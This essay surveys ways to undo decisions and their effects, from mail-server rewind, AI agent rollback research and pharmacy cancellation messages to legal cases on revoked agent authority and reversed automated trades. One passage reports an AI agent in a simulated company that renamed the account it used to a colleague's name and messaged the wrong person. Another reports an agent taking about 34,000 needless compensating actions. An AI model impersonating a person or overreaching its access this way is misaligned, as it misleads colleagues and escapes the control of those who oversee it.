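Brown and Patterson developed operator undo for the people who run servers. Suppose an operator installs a badly configured spam filter on Monday, and it deletes wanted mail until Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would remove the filter but lose two days of mail. Operator undo first rewinds the server, software and data together, to a time before the mistake. The operator then makes any repair, which can be as drastic as replacing the mail program. Finally, the system replays on the repaired server what users and outside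 senders have done since Monday.

For replay to work, a program between the server and its users records what each request was meant to do, such as delete a particular message. Replaying the resulting changes to the disk instead would bring back the filter's mistakes.

Replay can change results that users have already seen, so the system compares what each user originally saw with what the same request produces on replay. It accepts most differences silently, because a repair is meant to change things. If a message that a user has read is now missing or different, the system puts a note in the mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept this because virus filters already replaced suspicious mail with similar notes, but they had not tested it on people.

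Choices that users made based on the old version are harder to handle. Someone may have deleted a message because of its contents, which replay may then change. The system cancels the deletion, notifies the user and lets them decide whether to delete the message again.

When the server wrongly rejects mail, the commit point is when the sender receives the final failure notice. After that, replay must not deliver the message, because the sender may have made other arrangements. The prototype therefore sends a provisional notice at once that the server will keep trying, and typically waits four hours before sending the final one. If an operator fixes the fault within that hold period (a delay before others can rely on a decision), the message still arrives, but late.

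Brown and Patterson tested the prototype with simulated peak traffic for 10,000 users. The prototype added 62 milliseconds to an empty mail delivery and 484 milliseconds to a typical visit to a mailbox. They estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of records. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes. The storage system's built-in restore took only eight seconds, but it was irreversible.

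Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of peak activity took about 23 minutes to replay. Users could read their mail during replay but could not change anything, so undoing a mistake that lasted for days could restrict service for many hours. Brown and Patterson attributed the slow speed mainly to having to log in again for each request, which better software could avoid. They did not try to recall e-mail already sent to the internet.

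### Correcting one past entry

Rewinding a whole server is excessive if only one entry is wrong. *Retroactive Event*, a software design pattern that Martin Fowler published in 2005, corrects one past event and its consequences. It covers events that arrive late, have wrong details, or should have been rejected. The software has to store every event that changes its data so that it can rebuild the data by reprocessing them.

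Suppose a payroll agent wrongly moves an employee to a higher grade from March, and a manager reverses the decision at the end of May. The software goes back to just before the March entry and processes the later events without it. Reprocessing them would normally send three monthly contributions to the pension fund a second time. To prevent this, Fowler routes all messages to outside systems through gateways, which the software can block while it rebuilds its data.

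The software can then compare the messages it sent with the ones it should have sent. If the company paid the fund €180 a month and should have paid €150, it overpaid by €90 over three months. The software can correct that amount without changing the rest.

The comparison shows what is wrong outside the company, but not how to correct it. The fund might accept a negative contribution, insist on a form, or refuse because it has closed its accounts for the quarter. If the fund's software also handles retroactive events, the company can send the corrected entry and let the fund work out the consequences, but otherwise somebody has to phone the fund.

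### Aire: letting the other side decide

In *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (2013), Ramesh Chandra, Taesoo Kim and Nickolai Zeldovich describe Aire, a system that sends corrections between services with different owners. They built it to clean up after attacks, but a revoked decision poses the same problem, because a request that should never have gone out has changed data in several places.

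Each service that runs Aire logs its incoming and outgoing requests and the data they read or changed. To remove a bad request, a service restores the affected data and re-runs only the later requests that depended on it. If this changes something the service sent to another service, it sends a repair message to ask the other service to delete or replace an earlier request, add a missing one, or accept a new answer in place of an old one.

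The receiving service's developers write the rule for whether it complies, which might be to accept a correction only from the account that made the original request. This control removes the main objection to anti-messages. The repair is also asynchronous, so no service waits for the others. If one is offline, the rest finish their own repairs and keep the message meant for it until it returns.

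In the meantime, the services hold conflicting data. Chandra and colleagues argued that well-written programs can already cope with this, because other users may change shared data at any moment. If a file vanishes during a repair, a program that was using it can respond as if someone had deleted it. The argument is weaker for a service that guarantees old versions of a document never change. Such a service has to keep the wrong version and add a corrected one.

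In one test, an administrator's mistake in a login service let an attacker sign in as another user on Askbot, a question-and-answer site. The attacker posted a question containing code, which Askbot automatically copied to Dpaste, a site for sharing text. When the administrator used Aire to cancel the mistaken setting, the repair spread from the login service to Askbot, which removed the question, and then to Dpaste, which removed the code. Askbot had already sent a daily e-mail that mentioned the question, so Aire gave Askbot's administrator a corrected version as a compensating action. The repair did not remove any copies of the code that people had already downloaded.

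Aire recovered from all four attacks that the researchers staged. Running Askbot with Aire took 19% to 30% more processor time and 6 to 9 kilobytes of storage per request. That overhead is modest, but a service benefits only if the services it works with also run Aire. A company whose pension fund doesn't run it still has to phone the fund to get work undone.

### Agents that undo their own steps

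In the older systems, programmers usually knew in advance which steps a job could include. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its developers cannot write every possible rollback beforehand. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 handle this problem in different ways.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model plan the steps and then pair each one with a compensating action. Its worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with five bookings and a cancellation for each. The system stores booking numbers, cancellation deadlines and dependencies outside the model, which may lose track of them in a long conversation.

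Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding, two of them with a sudden disruption. None involved cancelling a purchase. In one problem, an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1 p.m., although under the original plan he was already there at 12:40. SagaLLM's permanent log of completed actions should prevent that kind of error. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but by their own account OpenAI's o1 also found a workable plan. They discuss individual cases and give no success rates, so the tests are weak evidence about reversing real bookings.

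The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the model. It logs every tool an agent uses. If a tool fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the completed steps from the log, starting with the latest. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, but in most of the tests a language model identified the pairs.

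In simulated customer service tasks, an agent could succeed either by finishing the job or by declining it without leaving side effects. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary LangGraph agent. SagaLLM's scores were within two points of RAC's, although Perera and colleagues had to modify its published code to make it run.

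They also wrote a test that closely resembles the Lisbon trip. The agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the first two. Each system had three attempts with each model.

| System | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The same, with instructions on recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM, modified | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
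| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but none of the systems reliably cancelled two flights, and the stronger model did not help. Systems can also undo too much. In another task, some machines broke down permanently, and the researchers let SagaLLM run without its usual limits. It replanned ten times and took about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before stopping. With real bookings, many of those actions would have incurred a cancellation fee.

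In RAC's published pseudocode, a failed compensating action ends the rollback and produces an error report for the user. On the Lisbon trip, the hotel's refusal would therefore leave the flight booked until somebody read the report. RAC also assumes that an action had no side effects if it finds no tool to reverse it. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, since stopping with an error whenever an agent prints something would disrupt normal work. But an agent has no tool for unsending an e-mail to a supplier either, so RAC would treat the supplier as unaffected.

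*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. The system rejects any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

STRATUS records the state of the service before each batch of up to 20 commands. It also scores how bad the fault is, based on active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse after the batch, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, the agent shuts down a program, installs a bad version and restarts it, which raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

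Chen and colleagues prove that the score never ends up worse than it started, assuming every undo restores the earlier state exactly. They accept that exact restoration is difficult for application data and for interactions with outside systems. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a batch. Restoring the score to 15 doesn't undo any error a customer got by trying to use the program while it was off.

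### Restoring the agent and repairing the rest

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the agent's own state. It saves the agent's working context (its instructions, messages and tool results) together with the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can restore the context and files from an earlier point it chooses, and leave itself a note about what went wrong.

In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before the mistake, kept its finished repairs and completed the task. A second agent, which could only continue from the mistake, failed because it could not recreate the original files exactly. A third started again from the beginning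 after each failure and had not finished after 26 restarts.

Across 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but leaves no note | 51.2% |
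| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

In the worst-performing version, the agent's memory was rewound but its surroundings were not, and it did much worse than an agent that never rewound. The same mismatch is likely whenever an agent has acted outside its workspace, because AgentRewind cannot reverse network requests or changes in other companies' systems. After a rewind, the agent's context may have no record of a payment the bank has already made. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current rollback tools can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

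They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name and the other colleague would still have had a puzzling message.

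Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not be enough, even when the agent has changed nothing outside itself. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. By this classification, restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody has yet checked a sample of these classifications by hand. None of the runs had changed a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show how often outside effects are the main obstacle.

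A rollback therefore needs two separate records. One is the saved state the agent returns to. The other must survive the rollback, and it lists the agent's actions that affected other people and what the organisation has since put right. Without it, the restored travel agent would have no record that the company is still paying for a room in Lisbon, or that the airline has already refunded the flight.

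The surviving record must also include the override. If the company restores the agent to its state before it approved the trip, that state won't include the manager's decision, and the agent may approve the trip again.

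## Does a reversal reach the people who act on the decision?

The company in the Lisbon example can look up the override in its own records, but the hotel and the airline will learn of it only if somebody tells them. Offices and hospitals seldom have anything as dependable as Time Warp's anti-messages, and anyone relying on a decision will keep acting on it if they don't hear that it has been reversed.

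The best measurements of this problem come from medicine, where a doctor's decision to stop a drug has to reach a pharmacy that still has permission to supply it. The main studies are American.

### Why pharmacies kept supplying stopped drugs

A doctor who prescribes a drug for a long-term condition often authorises several refills at once. The clinic's electronic health record sends the prescription to the pharmacy's software over a network, typically the one run by Surescripts. The pharmacy keeps the prescription on file, so the patient can collect refills without anyone asking the doctor again.

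When a doctor stopped a drug, the clinic's record changed but the pharmacy's usually didn't, because most clinics could send prescriptions electronically but not cancel them that way. Scientific American's *Pharmacies Dispense Meds Even after Docs Stop Prescription* points out that doctors could easily assume a stop order reached the pharmacy automatically, as the prescription had.

*CancelRx* (Chui, 2020) describes what happened instead at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system. The record put a message in an inbox shared by the clinic's medical assistants, and one of them was supposed to phone or fax the pharmacy. Some assistants called about every patient of the doctor they worked with. Others called only about drugs they considered risky, and some didn't know the inbox existed. The assistants had no formal training in the task.

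Patients could receive both the old drug and its replacement. A UW Health pharmacist interviewed for *CancelRx case study* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2023) described a woman whose doctor had switched her from atenolol, which was in short supply, to metoprolol, a similar heart drug. She didn't know metoprolol was a replacement, so she kept ordering atenolol and received both.

Estimates of how often pharmacies supplied stopped drugs vary widely. ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) describes a study in which Adrienne Allen and Thomas Sequist followed 83,902 stopped drugs at a Massachusetts group practice. All were drugs that can do serious harm, such as blood thinners and diabetes pills. Pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of them, or 1.5%, at least once in the next 12 months.

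A figure of 5% is more common in the literature. Watterson and colleagues attribute it to *Incidence and cost of medications dispensed despite electronic medical record discontinuation* (Baranowski, Peterson and colleagues, 2015), but that study found that 223 of 7,406 patients, or 3%, had received a drug after it had been stopped. The rate exceeded 5% only at mail-service pharmacies. The clinics and pharmacies shared an electronic record, so access to the right information did not prevent the mistake.

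The highest estimate comes from Johns Hopkins, where pharmacies had dispensed nearly 11% of cancelled electronic prescriptions. The figure appears in *The Power of Pharmacy Standards* (2025), a leaflet from NCPDP, the body that sets American pharmacy data standards. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Allen and Sequist counted drugs, Baranowski and colleagues counted patients, and the Johns Hopkins figure covers only electronic prescriptions.

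### Stop instructions in the notes field

As a workaround, some doctors who were replacing one drug with another typed an instruction to stop the old one into the new prescription. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) looked for such instructions in a random sample of 1.4 million new prescriptions from one week in November 2016. The researchers refined their search terms by hand because "DC", short for "discontinue", also matched the drug name Adcirca.

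In the study, 9,735 prescriptions, or 0.7%, included an instruction to stop or change another prescription. Most of these instructions were in the notes field, and about a fifth were in the directions for taking the drug. One instruction to stop an antidepressant was followed immediately by the billing codes of a savings scheme. Dose changes and replacement drugs each accounted for 39% of the instructions, and 18% either cancelled a mistaken order or gave no specific reason.

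The pharmacy's software cannot act on an instruction written in a notes field. If a busy pharmacist overlooks it, the pharmacy fills the new prescription and leaves the old one active, which is worse than losing the whole message. About a third of the 9,735 prescriptions involved drugs that are especially dangerous when given in error or have easily confused names. Yang and colleagues did not follow the patients, so they could not tell how many of the instructions pharmacists missed.

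### How CancelRx works

CancelRx is a message used only to cancel a prescription. It has been part of the American prescribing standard since 2010, but for years few organisations used it. Clinics had little to gain from sending it, and pharmacies from preparing to process it, until the other side adopted it too. Use began to spread in 2017, when Surescripts removed a financial barrier for pharmacies.

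1. The doctor stops the drug in the clinic's record, which sends a CancelRx message with the order number of the original prescription.
2. The pharmacy's software looks for that number. If it finds the prescription, it deactivates it at once, without waiting for a pharmacist.
3. If it finds no match, a pharmacist searches for the prescription by hand.
4. The pharmacy's system replies that it has approved or denied the cancellation. If it denies the request, or the message can't get through, the clinic's staff get a task in their inbox and have to follow it up.

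UW Health introduced the message in October 2017 at all its clinics and its 15 pharmacies. Chui's team compared the 12 months before with the 12 months after, week by week. They counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's software also showed the drug as stopped within 72 hours. Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, did the same for opioids, stimulants and benzodiazepines, which Chui's team had left out.

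*Understanding CancelRx* (2019) describes a three-month pilot in 2018 in which researchers at Johns Hopkins tracked 463 prescription cancellations. A later pilot study by Pitts, Yang and Woodroof (2022), *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety*, examined whether pharmacies still sold the stopped drugs.

| Place and measure | Before CancelRx | After CancelRx |
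|---|---|---|
| UW Health: drugs also cancelled at the pharmacy, excluding controlled drugs | 34% | 93% |
| UW Health: average time to cancellation for these drugs | About 12 hours | Same day |
| UW Health: average time to cancellation for controlled drugs | About 27 hours | Same day |
| Johns Hopkins: cancellations that the pharmacy confirmed | No figure | 92.4% |
| Johns Hopkins: cancelled electronic prescriptions that pharmacies still dispensed | Nearly 11% | None |

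The jump from 34% to 93% was immediate and lasted all year, so CancelRx very probably caused most of it. The 34% may be a little low, because the two systems' older records were hard to match and Chui's team may have missed some successes. The times are less precise because the pharmacy's software recorded only the date of each cancellation, so "12 hours" is an average of whole days. That average also leaves out cancellations the pharmacy never recorded, which were the more serious failures.

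For controlled drugs, the success rate had risen to about 30% in the year before CancelRx. Watterson and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a new state law, public alarm about opioids, and UW Health's switch from paper to electronic prescriptions for these drugs. A patient can take a paper prescription to any pharmacy, but an electronic one leaves a record of where it went, so staff knew which pharmacy to phone. A list of recipients can therefore help even if people still notify them manually.

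Both health systems tested CancelRx with their own pharmacies, and UW Health's pharmacists could read the clinic's record. A chain pharmacy without access to that record might do worse. The studies counted cancelled records, replies and sales, but did not measure how many injuries CancelRx prevented.

### Cancellations that still fail

In the Johns Hopkins pilot, the pharmacy denied 21 of the 463 cancellations (4.5%) and sent no response to 14 (3.0%). At the same combined rate, pharmacies would have denied or not answered about 21 million of the 277.8 million CancelRx requests that Surescripts reports for 2025. This estimate is rough because the pilot was small and software has changed since 2018.

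A pharmacy may deny a cancellation request because the prescription has expired, which leaves nothing to cancel. It may also deny one because the patient has moved the prescription to another pharmacy, where it may still be active, and the clinic may not know about the move. A medical assistant at UW Health said that when a prescription had been moved, she phoned the first pharmacy, found out where it had gone, and cancelled it there.

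A clinic that gets no response to a cancellation can't tell whether the drug is still available, just as a lost confirmation leaves it unclear whether a refund went through. Somebody has to check, and *Understanding CancelRx* lists failure to do so among the new risks that the system introduced.

Too many replies can also hide the ones that matter. From their tests, the Johns Hopkins researchers expected 340 of the 463 cancellations to put a message in a clinician's inbox. Of these, 21 would be denials and 319 would be approvals with a note from the pharmacy, so staff would have to open about 16 messages to find each failure.

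CancelRx doesn't work unless both the health system and the pharmacy have switched it on. In 2021, Chui told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that many health systems still hadn't. At Johns Hopkins, the system also didn't send cancellations for printed prescriptions.

Federal certification rules now cover part of this gap. ASTP/ONC's *New and Updated Electronic Prescription Functionality* (2025), a fact sheet from the US health department's technology office, lists the messages that prescribers' software must handle to be certified for electronic prescribing. They include the cancellation request, the response to it, and separate messages that relay acceptance of a transmission, confirm receipt and report errors. The separation matters because a receipt shows only that the request arrived, just as an acknowledgement from an agent's server doesn't show that the work has stopped. The software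 must also accept notices about whether the pharmacy has filled a prescription, from which a doctor can learn that the cancellation came too late.

### More messages for pharmacists

UW Health's pharmacists estimated that they received three to five cancellations a week before CancelRx. Afterwards they received 20 to 50. The medical assistants had somewhat less to do, but the pharmacists had to open and acknowledge every message, even when the software had already cancelled the prescription.

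Many of the CancelRx messages were useless to pharmacists, such as cancellations of antibiotics that the patient had finished long ago. None gave a reason. Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *CancelRx implementation*, watched pharmacists at work. Three months after the change, the pharmacists looked into 22 of 48 messages before acknowledging them. Six months later, they looked into 3 of 10. One pharmacist admitted in an interview that they hardly read the messages any more and dismissed them as "bogus, bogus, bogus".

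Ignoring a matched message does limited harm, since the software has already stopped the drug. But pharmacists who get into the habit may also dismiss one of the few messages that require them to find the prescription by hand, as 4 of the 48 did in the three-month observations. Watterson and colleagues suggest sending fewer pointless cancellations, including the reason for each one, and letting technicians sort the messages. The software could also clear matched cancellations automatically.

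That last suggestion would remove a check on mistaken cancellations. Pitts and colleagues found that CancelRx had cancelled some prescriptions unintentionally. One likely cause is that doctors may delete an entry from a patient's drug list either because they want the patient to stop taking the drug or only to tidy the list before renewing the prescription. At UW Health, the system sent a cancellation unless the doctor opted out, and one pharmacist checked the clinic's record every time to find out which the doctor had meant.

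Undoing a cancellation was very difficult. Staff said patients often forget their insurance card and pay cash, and the pharmacy agrees to bill the insurer once they bring the card. If a CancelRx message arrives before then, the pharmacy can't reactivate the prescription to correct the bill. Staff needed help from the IT and finance departments and the software vendor to fix the problem. A system that carries out cancellations instantly also needs a way to reverse them.

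UW Health's administrators considered switching CancelRx off because of the extra work, but they feared that doctors would not notice. Doctors would keep assuming that the pharmacy was receiving their cancellations and would not tell it any other way, which could be more dangerous than never having had the system. The administrators kept it on, partly because pharmacists had used it to catch some real problems.

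### Errors caught within minutes

CancelRx deals with decisions that may be months old, but hospital doctors also reverse many orders almost at once because they opened the wrong patient's record. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Jason Adelman and colleagues found a way to count these errors. Their retract-and-reorder measure identifies orders that a clinician places, withdraws within 10 minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

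To test the measure, they phoned clinicians soon after 223 such events, and the clinicians confirmed 170 (76%) as wrong-patient errors. The New York hospital system they studied had 6,885 such events in 2009, which suggests about 5,200 wrong-patient orders, or 14 a day. In a trial, making clinicians enter the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering cut the odds of such an event by 40%, compared with 16% for an alert they could dismiss with a click.

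Clinicians therefore catch thousands of wrong-patient orders while they are still easy to correct, often before a nurse or pharmacist has acted. Even a short hold period would prevent some of these orders from reaching anyone. But the measure doesn't show what share of all wrong-patient orders clinicians catch in time, because it counts only those they withdraw within 10 minutes. It leaves out errors that a nurse notices an hour later and errors that nobody ever notices.

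### Corrected test results

A corrected laboratory report is harder to act on than a cancelled prescription, because someone may have already based a treatment on the original result. Suppose a laboratory reports on Monday that a patient's blood is clotting too easily, and her doctor raises her dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. On Tuesday the laboratory discovers that it tested another patient's sample.

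When a laboratory finds an error in a reported test result, US federal rules require it to promptly tell whoever ordered the test and, where applicable, whoever is using the result. It must also issue a corrected report and keep a copy of the original. HL7, a widely used standard for exchanging medical data, has one status code for a correction to a final result and another for a result posted in error, for example to the wrong patient.

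But the patient is still taking too much warfarin. The corrected report changes the test result but not the prescription the doctor based on it. The doctor has to remember the connection, cancel the new prescription, phone the patient and probably repeat the test. If a different doctor has taken over her care, the correction may go to someone who no longer treats her. A record that the prescription depended on the test would let the software warn whoever is now responsible for the dose. Showing only the corrected result would be risky, because a new doctor could not tell why a colleague had raised the dose.

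Radiology often has the same problem overnight, when a trainee reads a scan and a senior radiologist checks it in the morning. The emergency department may have to treat the patient or send them home based on the provisional first reading. If the second reading differs and a failure to act could harm the patient, the American College of Radiology's guidance calls for more direct communication, such as a phone call, in addition to the amended report. Reserving calls for dangerous discrepancies avoids the many minor messages that made UW Health's pharmacists stop reading them.

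### Prescriptions that AI renews

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could handle that class by itself. They can block a mistaken renewal during that review, but a doctor who finds a mistake in a later one may have to cancel a prescription that the patient has already collected.

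The studies of CancelRx predate such systems, but they point to two weaknesses. First, renewal software may rely on an outdated drug list. If it had used the pharmacy's list for the woman who was switched to metoprolol, it could have renewed her atenolol as well. Second, a late cancellation of the original prescription might not have stopped the new one, which would have had its own order number. *Understanding CancelRx* identifies the general risk of failing to cancel every prescription for the same drug. Renewal software should therefore check for stop orders before it renews anything, and a doctor needs a way to stop a drug and not just one prescription for it.

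The other weakness is volume. If a faulty rule renews thousands of prescriptions, thousands of cancellations will go out at once. Software can handle the ones it matches, but if 4% to 5% are denied, clinic staff will have to make 40 to 50 calls for every thousand cancellations, some of them urgent.

### Requirements for other decisions

An organisation that wants its reversals to reach relying parties could copy the parts of CancelRx that work and fix the ones that don't:

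- The cancellation should be a separate type of message that software can act on, not a remark inside another message.
- It should carry the original decision's identifier so that the receiver can match it automatically. Anyone who transfers or renews the decision should keep a link to that identifier.
- The receiver should reply with what it has done, and distinguish between a decision it has stopped, one it has already acted on, one it has passed to somebody else and one it can't find.
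- If no reply comes, a named person should take over before the next effect is due. For a drug, that might be the next refill date. For the freezers that become a sale at midnight, it is that evening.

Only failures and doubtful cases should go to a person. Successful cancellations can go into a log.

The comparison with prescriptions has limits, because cancelling a prescription prevents the next supply but doesn't remove the tablets the patient has at home or has already taken. Someone has to tell the patient to stop, and sometimes arrange a blood test or an antidote as a compensating action. Suddenly stopping a drug such as atenolol can also be dangerous.

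Automation may make that conversation less likely. The pharmacists whom Watterson and colleagues observed told a patient or colleague about the change in 7 of 28 cases before CancelRx, and in 2 of 59 three months afterwards. Some of the earlier patients had raised the matter themselves, so the real drop may have been smaller. But many pharmacists assumed that the clinic had already told the patient, and the case of the two heart drugs shows that this isn't always true.

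In another respect, prescriptions are an unusually easy case, because the clinic knows which pharmacy received the prescription, both use the same order number, and a network already connects them. The Australian tax office had no such connection to Pintarich's bank. Even a prompt correction would have reached the bank only if Pintarich passed it on, and a borrower who needs the money may have a reason not to.

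## Who should bear the loss?

Telling everyone who relied on a decision that it has been reversed may not prevent every loss. If the freezer supplier hears at five o'clock that the company no longer wants the twenty freezers, the supplier may already have turned away another buyer. The supplier could absorb that loss, or the company, the maker of the purchasing agent or an insurer could pay for it.

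If the agent had authority when it placed the order, the company has a contract with the supplier, and a manager's change of mind doesn't end it. Unless the contract allows cancellation, the company has to take the freezers, negotiate a way out or pay damages.

### Orders after the authority has ended

An agent may also place an order after the company has revoked its authority. Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority.

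In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a trader to understand that his wife could buy goods on his credit. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept ordering and the trader, unaware of the illness, kept supplying her. When the husband recovered, he refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held him liable. Neither man was at fault, but the husband had given the trader a reason to trust her.

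The outsider's belief that the agent had authority must rest on something the principal said or did, such as paying for earlier orders. A supplier that has only the agent's word is not protected. A supplier can usually sue a human agent who falsely claimed authority. Software has no money, so a supplier that dealt with a software agent and cannot show apparent authority may have nobody to sue.

Suppose the manager revokes the agent's authority at 14:00, the agent orders more freezers at 15:00, and the supplier reads the company's e-mail about the revocation at 9:00 the next day. If the company has paid for the agent's orders before, it will probably have to honour this one and any others the agent places with the supplier in the 19 hours between the revocation and the supplier reading the e-mail.

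*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to shorten that interval. Each organisation would run a checkpoint that tests an agent's acts against its permissions and contracts before they go through. When the company revoked the agent's authority, its system would immediately notify the supplier's checkpoint, which would then refuse the agent's orders, including the 15:00 order in the example.

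The checkpoint works like the fences used in technical revocation, but the proposal adds a contract. The company and the supplier can agree in advance that a revocation sent this way counts as notice once the system has recorded it. They can also agree on which of them pays for orders that get through before then. A supplier that accepts an order after the check has failed would struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on the agent. The system also records when the company revoked the authority and when each checkpoint received the revocation, so a court could see how long the company was exposed.

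All this works only between organisations that have joined the scheme. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation would be needed to settle whether an entry in a public register counts as notice to everyone else, and they list empirical testing among the work still to do. A small supplier outside the scheme that takes orders by e-mail would be in much the same position as the trader in 1879.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

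In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a human's reversal of trades that software had agreed overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, an English firm, used software to trade on it. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning it constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that posted these offers. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no warning because its alerts were switched off. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining offers.

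Late on 19 April, the thin market caused the exchange's software to wrongly flag two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, and by then the best offers came from B2C2. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from other traders' orders. When there were too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which a director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

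In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The customers had far too little to pay. One owned about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had sold some 3,000 on its behalf.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine's chief technical officer decided to cancel the trades, and Quoine took back the bitcoin and returned the ether. By then, B2C2's software had sold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. The reversal left B2C2 with sales that the Quoine trades no longer covered, and B2C2 sued.

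### What the contract allowed

Under Quoine's terms, once the exchange had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its users, but the court disagreed because the clause made no exception for the exchange. The court also refused to imply a term letting Quoine reverse trades made at abnormal prices after a technical failure, which would have contradicted the written clause.

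Quoine had published a warning that it might cancel trades based on an "aberrant value". The court held that the warning had not become part of the contract, because Quoine had put it on its website in March 2017, in a statement of risks, without telling users that their contract was changing. The majority thought that the warning would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered values that differed from what a user had intended, but B2C2's software had quoted the price that Boonen had programmed.

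### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also acted unconscionably. These tests are hard to apply to software, because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

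The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the software made the contracts. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set it to exploit such mistakes. The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running when it lacked data and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. His 6:15 e-mail didn't count because it showed only what he knew after the trades.

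The majority also held that the two customers' mistake was about the circumstances, not about a term of the trades, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

The court held, by four votes to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. It left the amount of damages to a later stage. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine return the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since the trades that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

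### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the reversal stand. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the facts would have thought of the trades, and the answer was in B2C2's own e-mail. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not believe that people who trade through them accept the results of every obvious breakdown. He did not think Quoine's carelessness justified a loss of perhaps millions of dollars on one side and a windfall on the other.

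Mance's solution depended on little having happened by morning. He accepted that a court could refuse to undo the trades if B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin to a good-faith buyer. B2C2 had resold some, but nobody had argued that this prevented a reversal, so he treated it as something that might affect damages.

The majority's rule suits relying parties that trade by software, because they can resell at once without worrying that a human will object later. But it lets a firm keep money it knows it received through someone else's breakdown. A middle course would let an exchange reverse obvious errors if it compensated the other side for any losses from relying on the trade. B2C2 would then have recovered any loss on its resales but not kept the windfall.

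Clifford Chance, in *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), advises trading firms to adopt terms that cover technical failures. Such terms can still leave traders unsure which of their trades will stand. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Their rules allowed this, but the exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the trades had been made. Regulators later approved clearer thresholds.

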